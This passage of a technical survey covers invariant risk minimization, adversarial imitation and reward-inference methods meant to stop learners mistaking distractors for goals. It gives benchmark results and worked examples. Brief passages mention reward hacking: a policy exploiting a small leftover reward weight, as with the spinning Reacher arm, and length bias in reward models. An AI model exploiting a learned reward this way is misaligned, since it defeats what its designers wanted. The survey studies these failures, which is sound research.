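The derivative is zero if scaling all the predictions slightly up or down would not reduce the loss in that environment. If a predictor gives weight b to an input that agrees with the label in a fraction p of cases, the derivative is b(σ(b) − p), where σ turns b into a probability, as it did for reward gaps.

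| Predictor | Derivative, lab A | Derivative, lab B | Penalty (before multiplying by λ) | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x with weight 1.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.125 |
| z with weight 1.73 | −0.087 | 0.087 | 0.0150 | 0.845 |

The best weight for z on the combined recordings is 1.73, which is too low for lab A and too high for lab B. Without a penalty, the predictor that uses z has a clearly lower objective value than the one that uses x. The predictor that uses x has the lower value once the penalty weight λ exceeds about 19.

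If z equals x in every recording from both labs, the screen matches the label 75% of the time in each lab, and its best weight is 1.10 in both. Every pair of weights with w_x + w_z = 1.10 then has zero penalty and a total loss of 1.125, so the penalty no longer distinguishes the cup from the screen, whatever the value of λ.

A distractor can also avoid the penalty without copying x. Suppose z's errors are independent of x's, but z agrees with the label 75% of the time in both labs. The best weight on each input is then 1.10 in both labs, and IRM uses both inputs because that lowers the total loss to 0.926. If z later agrees with the label only 25% of the time, this predictor does no better than guessing, while x alone is still right 75% of the time. IRM removes correlations that vary between environments, so it treats a stable spurious correlation as part of the goal.

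### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 on images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, using the same percentages as the two labs. They gave digits from 0 to 4 one label and digits from 5 to 9 the other, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random. They coloured each digit red or green so that colour agreed with the label 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other, but only 10% in the test environment.

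| Method | Accuracy, training environments | Accuracy, test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without colour | 75% | 75% |

IRMv1 nearly matched the model that had no access to colour, even though colour was not labelled as the distractor. But the conditions were nearly ideal. There was one distractor with two values, the strength of its correlation with the label varied between known environments, and the digit's relation to the label was exactly constant. Kamath and colleagues also point out that Arjovsky and colleagues chose IRMv1's training settings partly by its accuracy in the test environment, but chose the settings for ordinary training arbitrarily.

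### More distractors than environments

Arjovsky and colleagues proved how many training environments are enough for IRM when the representation is linear. If the inputs have d dimensions and the representation keeps r of them, roughly d − r + d/r sufficiently different environments ensure that whatever is invariant in training is invariant everywhere. For 20 input dimensions and a representation that keeps 10, that is 12 environments. Two were often enough in their experiments, but they could not extend the proof to nonlinear representations.

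Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, found a sharper condition under a specific model of the data. They assume that the label shifts two groups of normally distributed features, invariant features that shift the same way in every environment and spurious features whose shift varies between environments. The learner has unlimited data from each environment and sees a mixture of all the features, from which it could in principle recover each one. If the mixture is linear, an exact solution to the IRM objective gives the right predictor if and only if there are more environments than spurious features.

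An example with two labs and two distractors shows why. Suppose the brightness of the screen and of a lamp, measured from a midpoint, average 2 and 1 for successes in lab A, and 1 and 2 in lab B. The averages for failures have the opposite sign, and each brightness has variance 1 around its average. Neither brightness is invariant alone, but their sum averages 3 for successes in both labs, with variance 2, so its best log-odds weight is 3 in both. The penalty for using the sum is therefore zero, and the sum predicts the label correctly about 98% of the time, far more often than the cup detector. A third lab where both distractors average 2 for successes would show that the sum is not invariant, because its best weight there would be 4.

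The nonlinear result is worse for invariant risk minimization. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the invariant features where training data are common, and every available feature elsewhere. Almost none of the training data fall outside the common region, so the penalty is almost the same as for a predictor that uses only the invariant features everywhere. In one version of their bound, with 1,000 spurious dimensions, at most about 3 in 100 trillion training inputs fall outside the region. In a test environment far enough from all the training environments, nearly every input falls outside it, and the predictor behaves as if it had come from ordinary training.

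This construction shows that a predictor can have a low IRM penalty without being invariant in new environments. It doesn't show that a network would learn such an odd predictor, since that depends on the network's inductive bias. But the objection is still serious, because IRM was supposed to reduce the reliance on inductive bias. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that the training environments must roughly cover the possible ones, in which case ordinary training would probably do about as well as IRM.

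### What the practical version misses

Kamath and colleagues found a problem that arises even with a single distractor. IRMv1 checks only whether rescaling all the predictions would help, while the original constraint rules out any improvement. Suppose x agrees with the label 90% of the time in both labs, and z agrees with it 80% of the time in lab A and 75% in lab B. The table gives squared-error losses for predictors that output a number between −1 and 1.

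| Predictor | Lab A | Lab B | New lab where z agrees 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Original IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, very large λ | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

IRMv1 depends on the screen even more than ordinary training does. When the detector and screen both indicate success, it predicts 0.956, but the correct averages are 0.946 in lab A and 0.929 in lab B. When only the detector indicates success, it predicts 0.294, but the correct averages are 0.385 in lab A and 0.5 in lab B. The first prediction is too high and the second is too low, but the errors cancel in the derivative in both labs, so the penalty is zero.

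Adding labs does not help if the screen agrees with the label more than 72% of the time in every lab. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on a version of Colored MNIST with these percentages, IRMv1 lost its advantage over ordinary training but did about as well, so the failure was milder in practice than in theory.

Finite data also make even a perfectly invariant input look slightly unstable. For example, x might agree with the label in 75.5%, 74.5% and 74.9% of the recordings from three labs. Kamath and colleagues show that a strict constraint then leaves only the predictor that always outputs 0. A moderate λ allows such differences, but nobody has a principled way to choose it.

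The performance of IRMv1 can also depend on the size of the correct weights. Xiao and Madhyastha (2021), in *A Call for Better Unit Testing for Invariant Risk Minimisation*, reran a regression test from the IRM literature in which the correct weights had all been 1, the same as the fixed w. IRMv1 beat ordinary training in all four set-ups when they drew weights of a similar size, but did worse in all four when they drew much smaller ones.

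### Benchmarks and the choice of λ

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine training methods on seven image collections, each divided into several domains. Both researchers had co-written the original IRM paper. Their benchmark, DomainBed, trains on all domains but one and tests on the one left out. Every method used the same network architecture, the same data augmentation and the same search over training settings, and the comparison required training 45,900 networks.

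Ordinary training averaged 67.0% and IRM 66.0%, and no method beat ordinary training by more than one point. The way of choosing settings mattered a lot on Colored MNIST, where the figures average over all three choices of hidden domain:

| How they chose the settings | Ordinary training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out data from the training domains | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Accuracy on a training domain left out in turn | 34.2% | 36.3% |
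| Accuracy on the hidden domain | 58.5% | 70.2% |

IRM has a clear advantage only when its hyperparameters are chosen using data from the test domain, which is supposed to be unseen. Tuning on held-out data from the training domains favours a small penalty weight λ, because using colour improves accuracy there. For goal inference, the designer would therefore need at least a few judgments from a situation in which the distractor misleads, and could also train on those judgments directly.

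DomainBed is a less convincing test of IRM's main idea than these averages suggest. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that in every dataset except Colored MNIST, the domains change how the images look but probably not how they relate to the labels. If no correlation with the label changes across domains, IRM has little to remove. Arjovsky and colleagues had expected ordinary training to do well when people label images consistently. So DomainBed shows that IRM is a poor general-purpose replacement for ordinary training, but it is weaker evidence about how IRM performs on data with a strong distractor whose correlation with the label varies.

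### Later variants

V-REx (Krueger et al., 2020) penalizes the variance of the loss across environments. In the two labs, the predictor that uses z has losses of 0.336 and 0.509, while the one that uses x has a loss of 0.562 in both. V-REx therefore also favours x if the penalty is large enough. *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation* (Cheng et al., 2026) describes V-REx as more stable in practice than IRM. *RMBRec* (2026) reports the same for a recommender system, although every IRM variant tested there beat the model without an invariance penalty.

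However, V-REx makes the stronger assumption that outcomes are equally noisy in every lab. If they are noisier in one lab, even the correct predictor has a higher loss there, and V-REx penalizes that predictor. Rosenfeld and colleagues also show that their negative results apply to V-REx and similar objectives.

Another variant deals with goals that the inputs reveal perfectly. Suppose the cup detector never makes a mistake. A predictor with weight 10 on x and 3 on z then gives the correct label a probability of at least 0.999 in every case, so its loss and penalty are close to zero and z keeps its weight. This does not harm a classifier, but a policy that optimizes a reward can exploit a small leftover weight, as happened with the spinning arm in the Reacher task. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) describes the variant, in which Ahuja and colleagues add a limit on how much information the representation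 may keep.

Better optimization can also help. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) compares two ways of enforcing the IRMv1 penalty on two versions of Colored MNIST. The first gave a test loss of 0.69 on both versions, the same as a model that assigns every label a probability of one half. The second gave 0.69 on one version and 0.47 on the other. The paper's own variant, MRI, reached 0.64 and 0.29 at best, compared with 0.58 and 0.24 for a model that had the right features from the start.

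*From Objectives to What Models Learn* (2026) suggests one reason training might go wrong, using a predictor whose weight is the product of two trainable numbers. When these numbers are small, the ordinary loss acts on them at second order, but the IRMv1 penalty acts only at fourth order. The penalty may therefore be too weak near the start of training to stop the model from learning a distractor.

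### The dispute in 2026

The most favourable recent evidence comes from text classification. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, trained classifiers on book reviews, news articles and film descriptions, each with a misleading shortcut. In one set-up, the word "pine" or "ash" appeared throughout a film description, depending on its genre. The shortcut's correlation with the label differed in strength between two training environments and reversed in the test. The table gives test accuracy with ordinary training, then with IRMv1.

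| Source of the shortcut | Book reviews | News articles | Film descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label determines it | 11.7% / 67.2% | 41.7% / 79.8% | 14.7% / 72.8% |
| A hidden common cause | 50.1% / 63.8% | 24.4% / 69.9% | 62.2% / 69.1% |
| Selective collection of examples | 54.4% / 72.1% | 75.6% / 83.6% | 20.9% / 70.1% |

IRMv1 outperformed ordinary training in all nine set-ups by 6.9 to 58.1 points on data that differed from the training data, but did 2.2 to 11.7 points worse on data like the training data. A small difference between the environments was often enough to start reducing its reliance on the shortcut, and larger differences generally helped more. With no difference, it did no better than ordinary training.

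Grunenwald and colleagues then used a naturally occurring correlation between gender and profession in online biographies. They resampled the biographies so that gender matched the stereotype for the profession 99% of the time in one environment and 80% in the other, and reversed the pattern in the test. IRMv1 raised average accuracy over ten pairs of professions from 43.4% to 78.8%, and accuracy improved for every pair. For attorneys and paralegals, though, it reached only 47.1%, slightly worse than guessing.

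The benefit was smaller when the shortcut carried some meaning. In film reviews, Grunenwald and colleagues inserted Morgan Freeman's name mostly into positive reviews and Adam Sandler's mostly into negative ones. With ordinary training, a misleading name lowered accuracy by 18.6 points. IRMv1 with λ = 100 cut this to 4.9 points, but overall test accuracy fell from 73.9% to 70.4%. With λ = 10, overall accuracy rose slightly to 74.5%, but a misleading name still lowered accuracy by 14.6 points.

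Grunenwald and colleagues chose λ by accuracy on reversed shortcuts, which raises the same concern as in Colored MNIST. In their search, when shortcuts had a hidden common cause, ordinary training beat IRMv1 at every λ they tried, on all three datasets and at all four levels of label noise. Ordinary training scored much higher in these runs than in the main experiment, so the shortcut probably did less damage in them. IRM's constraint may hurt accuracy more than it helps if the distractor does little damage to begin with.

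These results fit the theory better than they might seem to. Each set-up had two environments and essentially one shortcut, and Rosenfeld and colleagues' linear condition allows success in such cases. The classifier was also linear, because Grunenwald and colleagues froze the language model and trained only a final layer. They acknowledge that a fully trained network might satisfy the penalty without becoming invariant, so their study does not resolve the nonlinear objection.

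They report a similar pattern in earlier work on language, where IRM brought little benefit when researchers used naturally occurring genres of text as environments, and did better when they built environments to differ in a known bias. *Against All Likelihood* (2026) defends the general idea, arguing that invariance across distributions is a better guide to truth than probability under a single one, and compares checking for invariance to seeking a second medical opinion. But the dispute about IRM is mostly about whether a practical penalty can find the right invariance with the environments available.

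Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, construct problems in which the data are sufficient to identify the invariant features but, assuming a related problem is computationally hard, no efficient algorithm can find them. They also show that, in their model, halving the difference between environments quadruples the number of examples required.

### Where the environments come from

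Someone has to divide the data into environments, and this choice can introduce knowledge about the distractor or destroy the invariance. Arjovsky and colleagues note that a random split is useless because both halves have the same correlations. Peters and colleagues show that splitting by something the target doesn't affect, such as a condition fixed beforehand, is safe.

Splitting the data by the suspected distractor can backfire. Suppose a designer divides lab A's recordings by screen colour. When the detector indicates success, 96% of the attempts in front of a blue screen are successes, but only 25% of those in front of a grey one. The detector now looks unstable, so IRM would penalize it. A designer who already suspects the screen should instead mask it, or create two environments that each contain both colours but differ in how strongly colour correlates with success.

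*Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift* (2026) proposes checking a division of the data into environments before training, by measuring how well each feature alone predicts which environment an example came from. It treats an invariance penalty as ineffective if no feature carries at least 0.05 nats of information about the environment. This rule can be too strict. In both labs, the screen is blue half the time and the detector indicates success half the time, so neither input alone gives any information about the lab, yet the penalty still separates the two inputs. A more direct check is whether each feature's relation to the label changes between environments.

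Applying IRM to demonstrations is also difficult because the obvious environments are different people or workplaces, and the people may want different things. If one demonstrator cares about keeping the cup away from the laptop and another doesn't, the penalty treats that part of the goal as a spurious correlation.

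## Invariance constraints in imitation and reward inference

Imitation methods that use invariance must choose which differences in the data to ignore. Some ignore differences between demonstrators. Others start from the difference between the expert's footage and the learner's, which adversarial imitation derives its reward from.

### Why a discriminator relies on irrelevant differences

A discriminator can succeed on an irrelevant difference such as shade, and a short calculation shows how much this weakens the reward. Let D(s) be the probability that the discriminator assigns to frame s coming from the expert. Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, use the reward

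R(s) = −log(1 − D(s))

Suppose the cup is on the tray in 80% of the expert's frames and 20% of the learner's, and nothing else differs. The best discriminator then gives D = 0.8 when the cup is on the tray and D = 0.2 when it isn't. The rewards are 1.61 and 0.22, so training favors moving the cup onto the tray.

Suppose the expert's footage is also slightly darker, and the shade of each learner frame multiplies the odds that it came from the learner by 3,000. The rewards drop to about 0.0013 and 0.0001. The cup still earns more reward on the tray, but the gap is roughly a thousand times smaller, so the policy learns very little from it.

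This gets worse as the learner improves at the task. Once the cup is also on the tray in 80% of the learner's frames, only the shade still helps to tell the two apart.

Żołna and colleagues found that a discriminator trained to tell an expert's behavior from a learner's can rely on details irrelevant to the task. They used 100 human demonstrations of a simulated task in which a robot arm lifts a red cube. In one version, they added a blue and a green block that had no bearing on the task. The discriminator memorized where the blocks started in each demonstration. It confidently recognized those demonstrations as the expert's but mistook 25 new demonstrations of the same task for the learner's behavior. The learner did much better when its episodes started from block positions in the demonstrations, because the discriminator could no longer use those positions to tell the two apart.

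General regularization doesn't solve this problem, because the discriminator needs the cube's position to give a useful reward, and its input shows the other blocks just as clearly.

### TRAIL

TRAIL, the method that Żołna and colleagues propose, gives the discriminator examples of differences that it should ignore. It collects frames from the expert and the learner that only irrelevant features can tell apart. The first ten frames of each episode usually serve this purpose, since neither has done much of the task by then. The discriminator maximizes

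L = G(s_E, s_A) − 1[accuracy ≥ ½] · G(ŝ_E, ŝ_A)

G is the usual objective for distinguishing the expert's frames s_E from the learner's frames s_A, and ŝ_E and ŝ_A are the early frames from each. If the discriminator classifies at least half of the early frames correctly, the second term trains it to do worse on them, so a designer doesn't have to list the distractors.

TRAIL also restarts an episode once the discriminator's score has stayed above the episode's median for ten steps. This keeps successful behaviour rare in the learner's data, so success still distinguishes the expert from the learner. Żołna and colleagues added the same early stopping to one version of GAIL to isolate the effect of the constraint.

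The scores below are the number of steps, out of 200, in which the cube is lifted. They are approximate and show the best result in the first 12 hours of training.

| Task | Data augmentation | GAIL with early stopping | TRAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift the cube | yes | 165 | 155 |
| Lift the cube | no | 115 | 165 |
| Lift it with two extra blocks present | yes | 30 | 180 |
| Lift it with two extra blocks present | no | 5 | 10 |

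The constraint made a large difference when there were extra blocks, but only with augmentation. TRAIL may have needed both because ten frames from each of 100 demonstrations are few enough for a network to memorize.

TRAIL also reached the expert's level on four other set-ups, including stacking and insertion, to which Żołna and colleagues had not deliberately added distractors. GAIL with early stopping did worse on all four and failed at insertion. An agent trained on the true reward, given only while the task was solved, learned only to lift. A learned reward can thus be easier to optimize than a correct one that gives no credit for partial progress.

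In another test, the gripper was light in one set of footage and dark in the other. TRAIL did better than the human demonstrators, while GAIL with early stopping got worse despite augmentation.

Żołna and colleagues also tested a reward that was always 1 for the expert's frames and 0 for the learner's, as if the discriminator could tell them apart perfectly by an irrelevant cue. The learner still reached about half of TRAIL's score on plain lifting, because its training data included the expert's frames along with their rewards. With extra blocks, it scored below 5. A learner can therefore make some progress even when the reward is the same for its good and bad attempts, so a moderate score is weak evidence that the discriminator has learned the goal.

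These experiments show that TRAIL can keep a reward informative, which is only part of avoiding goal misidentification. The learner couldn't change the gripper's colour or the starting positions, so these cues made the reward useless but didn't give the learner a wrong goal to pursue. A screen that the robot can switch to blue is more dangerous. If the screen is grey at the start of every episode and turns blue in the demonstrations just as the cup lands on the tray, the early frames don't differ in colour, so TRAIL wouldn't stop the discriminator from rewarding blue.

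### The IRM penalty on a discriminator

Invariant risk minimization is one way to use differences between demonstrators. Ovinnikov and Buhmann (2023) added the IRMv1 penalty to the discriminator's loss in *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance*. They suggest that the variation could come from several experts' demonstrations or from footage of the learner at different stages of training.

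The claim that the penalty needs no explicit division of the data into environments is doubtful. In a single pooled dataset, the best ordinary discriminator already has zero penalty, because rescaling its predictions can't improve them. A discriminator that gives even odds to every frame also has zero penalty. Without a division, the penalty may reduce a discriminator's overconfidence, but it can't separate stable cues from unstable ones.

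Ovinnikov and Buhmann's results are mixed on a simple task in which an agent moves to a target in two dimensions. The ten expert trajectories passed through different intermediate points. They describe the penalty's effect as consistently positive, but in their table the penalized version did better in 16 of 32 comparisons with unpenalized runs. With GAIL and two discriminator updates per round, it did worse at all four penalty strengths.

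The penalty had better results on four simulated walking robots, where it raised the average score in all 16 combinations of robot, imitation method and policy-training algorithm. For example, AIRL's score on the two-legged Walker2d rose from 2,356 to 4,213, and GAIL's on the four-legged Ant rose from 2,163 to 4,291. But the score was the true reward for walking, and some learners far outscored their demonstrators even without the penalty. On the one-legged Hopper, GAIL without the penalty reached 3,080 from demonstrations that averaged 1,710. So a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that the learner has inferred more of what the demonstrators wanted.

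### Experts as environments in reward inference

Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024), in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, apply the penalty to inverse reinforcement learning and keep each expert's data separate. They assume all the experts at least partly pursue the same reward but also have their own preferences, such as a favourite route. If the data are pooled, the preference of whoever contributed most becomes part of the learned reward.

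For maximum-entropy IRL, the penalty takes a simple form. The slope of the log-likelihood with respect to the feature weights is the difference between the demonstrations' average features and the model's. Squaring this gives the penalty for expert e:

penalty_e = ‖ E_e[φ(ζ)] − E_model[φ(ζ)] ‖²

Here φ(ζ) denotes the features that a neural network computes from trajectory ζ. The training objective combines this penalty with the usual likelihood, and the penalty's gradient updates the network. The network can lower the penalty by reducing the influence of features on which the experts differ.

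In the first experiment, an agent crosses a grid from the bottom left corner to the top right. Three groups of experts take three different paths and contribute 40, 10 and 1 trajectories. Suppose one feature records whether a trajectory took the first path. This feature averages 1 in the first group and 0 in the other two. A model that fits the pooled data takes that path 78% of the time, so the squared gaps between its average and the three groups' averages are 0.05, 0.62 and 0.62. For a feature that records reaching the goal corner, all three groups average 1, so the gaps are zero once the model always reaches the goal. The penalty therefore favours the goal over the popular path.

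A blue screen in the goal corner would escape the penalty, because its feature would also average 1 in every group.

Ovinnikov and colleagues also allow the experts to differ in their starting positions or the physics of their environments. The model's averages must then come from the same conditions as each expert's. Otherwise, an expert who started farther away would seem to prefer long routes.

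The gridworld results are pictures of the learned rewards. Without the penalty, or with a standard penalty on large weights, the reward followed the recorded paths too closely. With the invariance penalty, it formed a smoother slope that allowed for all three paths. In a second grid, five groups of 50 trajectories each moved from left to right, and only the invariance penalty recovered a reward that increased to the right. The paper suggests that such rewards would still work if someone added obstacles, but this was not part of the experiment. (The figure caption gives the first grid's trajectory counts as 400, 25 and 3 instead of 40, 10 and 1. The first path would then make up 93% of the data, so the imbalance is large either way.)

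### Transfer to changed physics

The second experiment is a better test, because new policies had to optimize the learned rewards. For each of five simulated robots, Ovinnikov and colleagues used adversarial training to learn a reward from ten demonstrations. They then discarded the policy trained alongside the reward and trained a new one from scratch on the learned reward for a million steps. For this retraining, they changed the robot's body mass, joint range or actuator range, or the ground friction. They used the true reward only to score the new policy.

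The table shows the results for AIRL with changed body mass. The smoothness penalty limits how sharply the reward can change with its input.

| Robot | Demonstrations | No penalty | Smoothness penalty | Invariance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,168 | 581 ± 1,049 | 1,194 ± 1,583 | 1,880 ± 935 |
| Walker2d | 3,565 | −3 ± 1 | 3,388 ± 1,586 | 4,163 ± 517 |
| Hopper | 3,119 | 78 ± 88 | 3,383 ± 234 | 3,335 ± 222 |
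| HalfCheetah | 4,341 | 2,046 ± 461 | 4,389 ± 727 | 4,478 ± 533 |
| Humanoid | 4,774 | 4,452 ± 1,759 | 1,789 ± 1,643 | 5,108 ± 119 |

On Walker2d, the reward without a penalty was useless for training a new policy. The smoothness penalty alone produced about four-fifths of the improvement, and on Hopper it did slightly better than the invariance penalty. The invariance penalty had its clearest advantage on Humanoid, where the smoothness penalty made results worse. On Ant, the variation between runs was larger than the difference between the two penalties.

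The pattern holds fairly widely. Across three learning methods, five robots and four kinds of physical change, the invariance penalty had the highest average in 55 of 60 comparisons. It also did considerably better than the alternatives in the simulated Lunar Lander when gravity, wind or turbulence changed.

But the way the penalty strengths were chosen favours the new method. Ovinnikov and colleagues tried combinations of five invariance strengths and three smoothness strengths, both including zero, and picked the best for each robot. If they ran every combination, 12 of the 15 included the invariance penalty, while only two used smoothness alone. Even if all these settings were equally good and their scores differed only by independent, normally distributed noise, the best of 12 would beat the best of two by about one standard deviation on average. Choosing the strengths by their true scores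 also requires knowing the true reward. Ovinnikov and colleagues describe having to tune the penalty for each environment as the method's main limitation.

The demonstrators are also less diverse than the method's motivation suggests. The demonstrations came from pretrained policies, with random noise added to an action 30% of the time. This varies the trajectories but doesn't simulate people with different habits or workplaces with different distractors. No feature tracked the goal for one expert but not for another, and IRM needs that difference to separate the feature from the goal.

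The experiment therefore provides decent evidence that the penalty can make a learned reward more useful when the physics changes, much like the tests of chosen environments by Kleine Buening and colleagues. It provides little evidence about a reward model that has mistaken a blue screen for the goal, because the inputs were descriptions of the robot's state and none of the changes moved or recoloured a distractor. Ovinnikov and Buhmann had left images to future work in the earlier paper.

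The two papers also report the benefit at different stages of training. In the 2023 paper, the penalty improved policies that trained together with the discriminator. An appendix to the 2024 paper reports no significant effect at that stage, but does report one after retraining. The experiments differ in their demonstrations and penalty strengths, so neither result refutes the other, but the discrepancy makes it harder to attribute the gains to the removal of spurious correlations.

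### Hiding the environment from the policy

Another approach removes from the representation anything that reveals which environment an observation came from. In *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs*, Zhang, Lyle and colleagues (2020) consider environments that share hidden states and rules but look different. They train a classifier to guess the environment from the representation, and train the representation to make the classifier fail. A separate part of the model stores what is specific to each environment, and the model has to predict the next observation from this part and the representation together.

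The theory also explains why a representation must keep more than the inputs to the reward. In the game of balancing a pole on a cart, the reward depends only on the cart's position and the pole's angle, but predicting future reward also requires their speeds.

Most of their experiments used a known reward or only tested predictions of how the environment would change. In one imitation test, a policy trained on two camera angles predicted the expert's actions from a third. Its error grew during training, but much more slowly than the baselines'. They also tried IRM on the prediction task and found it "very brittle to tune in practice".

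*Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies* (Bica, Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2023) adapts this approach to learning from recordings, without a reward or further practice. It adds a term that keeps the policy close to situations the expert visited. One experiment used hospital records to predict when doctors put patients on a ventilator. The researchers added artificial variables that matched the doctors' decisions 10% and 20% of the time in the two training environments and 80% of the time in the test environment.

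The method predicted 85.5% of the decisions correctly, compared with 79.4% for the best existing method. Adding the IRMv1 penalty to four existing methods improved one slightly and made the other three worse. On control tasks, the penalty generally brought no improvement and made training less stable.

The hospital test was not very severe, though. A policy that relied entirely on the added variables would have learned to do the opposite of what they indicated, and would have scored only about 20% in the test. Ordinary behavioural cloning scored 78.3%, so it must have relied mainly on the patients' measurements.

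Requiring a representation to hide the environment also differs from IRM's requirement, and it can fail where IRM works. In the earlier example with two labs, the screen's colour alone doesn't help the classifier identify the lab, so a representation containing only that colour meets the requirement. But if 80% of attempts succeed in one lab and 20% in the other, the classifier can identify the lab correctly 80% of the time from whether the cup is on the tray. Training would then push the representation to discard the goal. Bica and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the relevant part of the state has the same distribution in every environment, which seems unlikely when demonstrators differ in skill.

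*Invariant Representation Learning for Generalizable Imitation* (Jabri, Papadakis et al., 2024) proposes a loss that needs no environment labels and draws on work on robustness to adversarial inputs. Not needing labels makes the loss easier to apply to pooled demonstrations, but it also means the loss itself has to supply the information about what should stay constant.

### Features that predict the agent's own actions

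A representation can also learn what to keep from the agent's actions. RILIR, which Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Visual Imitation Learning with Inverse Dynamics Representations*, introduced, looks at two successive images and predicts the action between them. This is called an inverse dynamics model. Its loss is

L = E[ (f(φ(o_t), φ(o_{t+1})) − a_t)² ] + L_value

Here φ turns an image o into a short vector, f predicts the action a_t, and L_value is the error in predicting future reward. A film playing behind the robot usually doesn't help predict the robot's action, so the first term doesn't train φ to encode the film. RILIR then computes its own reward from φ by measuring how closely the learner's trajectories match the expert's and adding a discriminator's score.

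The expert's videos were clean, while the learner practised with changed backgrounds, white noise or randomly masked images. With noise or masking, RILIR came close to the expert's performance and learned faster than the other methods. On four manipulation and locomotion tasks with masking, it performed within 5% of the expert. Changed backgrounds were much harder, although RILIR still did better than the alternatives. Removing the inverse dynamics term lowered final performance, especially on the harder of two tasks.

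The same objective can discard a goal that the agent doesn't control. For example, a gripper on a rail might have to carry a cup to a tray that stands at the left end in half the episodes and at the right end in the others. The gripper's position in two successive images shows which way it moved. The tray's position adds nothing to the prediction, so a φ that contains only the gripper's position brings the first term to zero.

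If φ omits the tray, the value term doesn't correct the omission. It predicts the reward that RILIR computes from φ, and that reward can't depend on where the tray is. A learner that always moves left would then closely match half of the expert's trajectories but still deliver the cup to the wrong end half the time.

The loss doesn't require φ to keep the tray's position, but the network may still keep it. It may have spare capacity, and if the gripper sometimes slips, the tray's position helps to predict what the expert was trying to do. The published tests were unlikely to reveal this kind of omission, because their goals mostly concerned the robot's own body, such as standing up, or an object it moved, such as a drawer.

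Training a representation to predict actions can also preserve the wrong features. In de Haan and colleagues' driving example, the dashboard light strongly indicates the driver's last action, so keeping it helps an inverse dynamics model predict that action.

### Invariance in training language models

Recent work on language models applies similar constraints to features such as response length. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) aims for counterfactual invariance, meaning that changing only a response's length would not change its reward. Since a dataset rarely contains two versions of a response that differ only in length, the method requires the reward to be statistically independent of length, which is a weaker condition.

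The paper notes that independence is necessary but not sufficient. Suppose a reward model gives long answers +1 and short ones −1 on half of all prompts, and does the reverse on the other half. Long and short answers then receive the same mix of rewards overall, so reward is independent of length. Yet making a long answer short, or a short one long, would reverse its reward.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* splits the representation of a response into a causal part, which predicts the preference, and a non-causal part. Adversarial training removes information about the reward from the non-causal part, while a reconstruction term makes the two parts retain the response's content between them. The paper evaluates the method on mathematics and open-ended dialogue, and tests for bias towards long or sycophantic responses.

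That adversarial step alone can't identify length as a distractor. If people in the training data usually preferred longer answers, length helps predict the reward, so training pushes it out of the non-causal part, and the causal part may be the only place left to encode it.

An invariance penalty can also make a model worse where its data are most reliable. *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) considers two contexts, one with trustworthy feedback (the anchor) and one with noisy feedback. Suppose the loss is 0.2 in the anchor and 0.6 in the noisy context. With a V-REx penalty of weight 10, the objective is the average loss plus ten times the variance of the two losses, or 0.4 + 10 × 0.04 = 0.8. Raising the anchor's loss to 0.4 lowers the objective to 0.5 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.6, although the model is now worse in the anchor and no better in the noisy context.

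The paper's remedy is to treat the anchor's loss as a fixed reference in the penalty, so that the penalty pushes only the noisy context's loss towards it. Performance on the anchor can still get worse indirectly, because both contexts share a network. The same approach might suit demonstrations from a careful expert and a less careful one, but only if it is known which is which.

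## Control benchmarks with added distractors

Researchers often test the methods described so far on standard robot-control tasks with a moving background, changed colours or extra objects. A high score shows that a policy can do its task despite these changes. It may also suggest that a learner would infer the right goal, depending on how the distractors behave during training and where the reward comes from.

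### The Distracting Control Suite

*The Distracting Control Suite* (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) uses six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard collection of simulated control problems. The six tasks include swinging up a pole on a cart and making a simulated cheetah run. The agent sees only camera images, and the simulator supplies the true reward, up to 1,000 per episode. In the original tasks, the camera, lighting and background never change, so every change in the image is relevant to the task.

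The suite adds three kinds of distraction. A number β between 0 and 1 sets how strong the colour and camera changes can be.

- Clips from real videos replace the background. The program picks a clip at random for each episode, and more clips make the task harder.
- The red, green and blue values of every object shift by a random amount of up to β.
- The camera moves around the scene and tilts by up to 90β degrees, and its distance varies between 1 − 0.5β and 1 + 1.5β times the original.

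In the static setting, the background, colours and camera change only between episodes. In the dynamic setting, the background video plays while the colours and camera drift. The easy benchmark combines all three distractions with β = 0.1 and four videos, and the medium one uses β = 0.2 and eight videos.

Stone and colleagues compared two algorithms. Soft actor-critic (SAC) trains a policy alongside a network that estimates future reward. QT-Opt trains only the estimating network and searches for the action with the highest estimate. They ran each algorithm alone and with each of two kinds of augmentation. RAD crops each image once at random, and DrQ averages the estimates over two random crops. The table gives the average return after 500,000 steps.

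| Method | No distractions | Easy, static | Easy, dynamic | Medium, static | Medium, dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 265 | 94 | 98 | 76 | 86 |
| SAC + RAD | 836 | 182 | 270 | 113 | 89 |
| SAC + DrQ | 808 | 166 | 199 | 126 | 89 |
| QT-Opt | 372 | 149 | 118 | 109 | 87 |
| QT-Opt + RAD | 820 | 317 | 343 | 165 | 103 |
| QT-Opt + DrQ | 801 | 299 | 265 | 170 | 102 |

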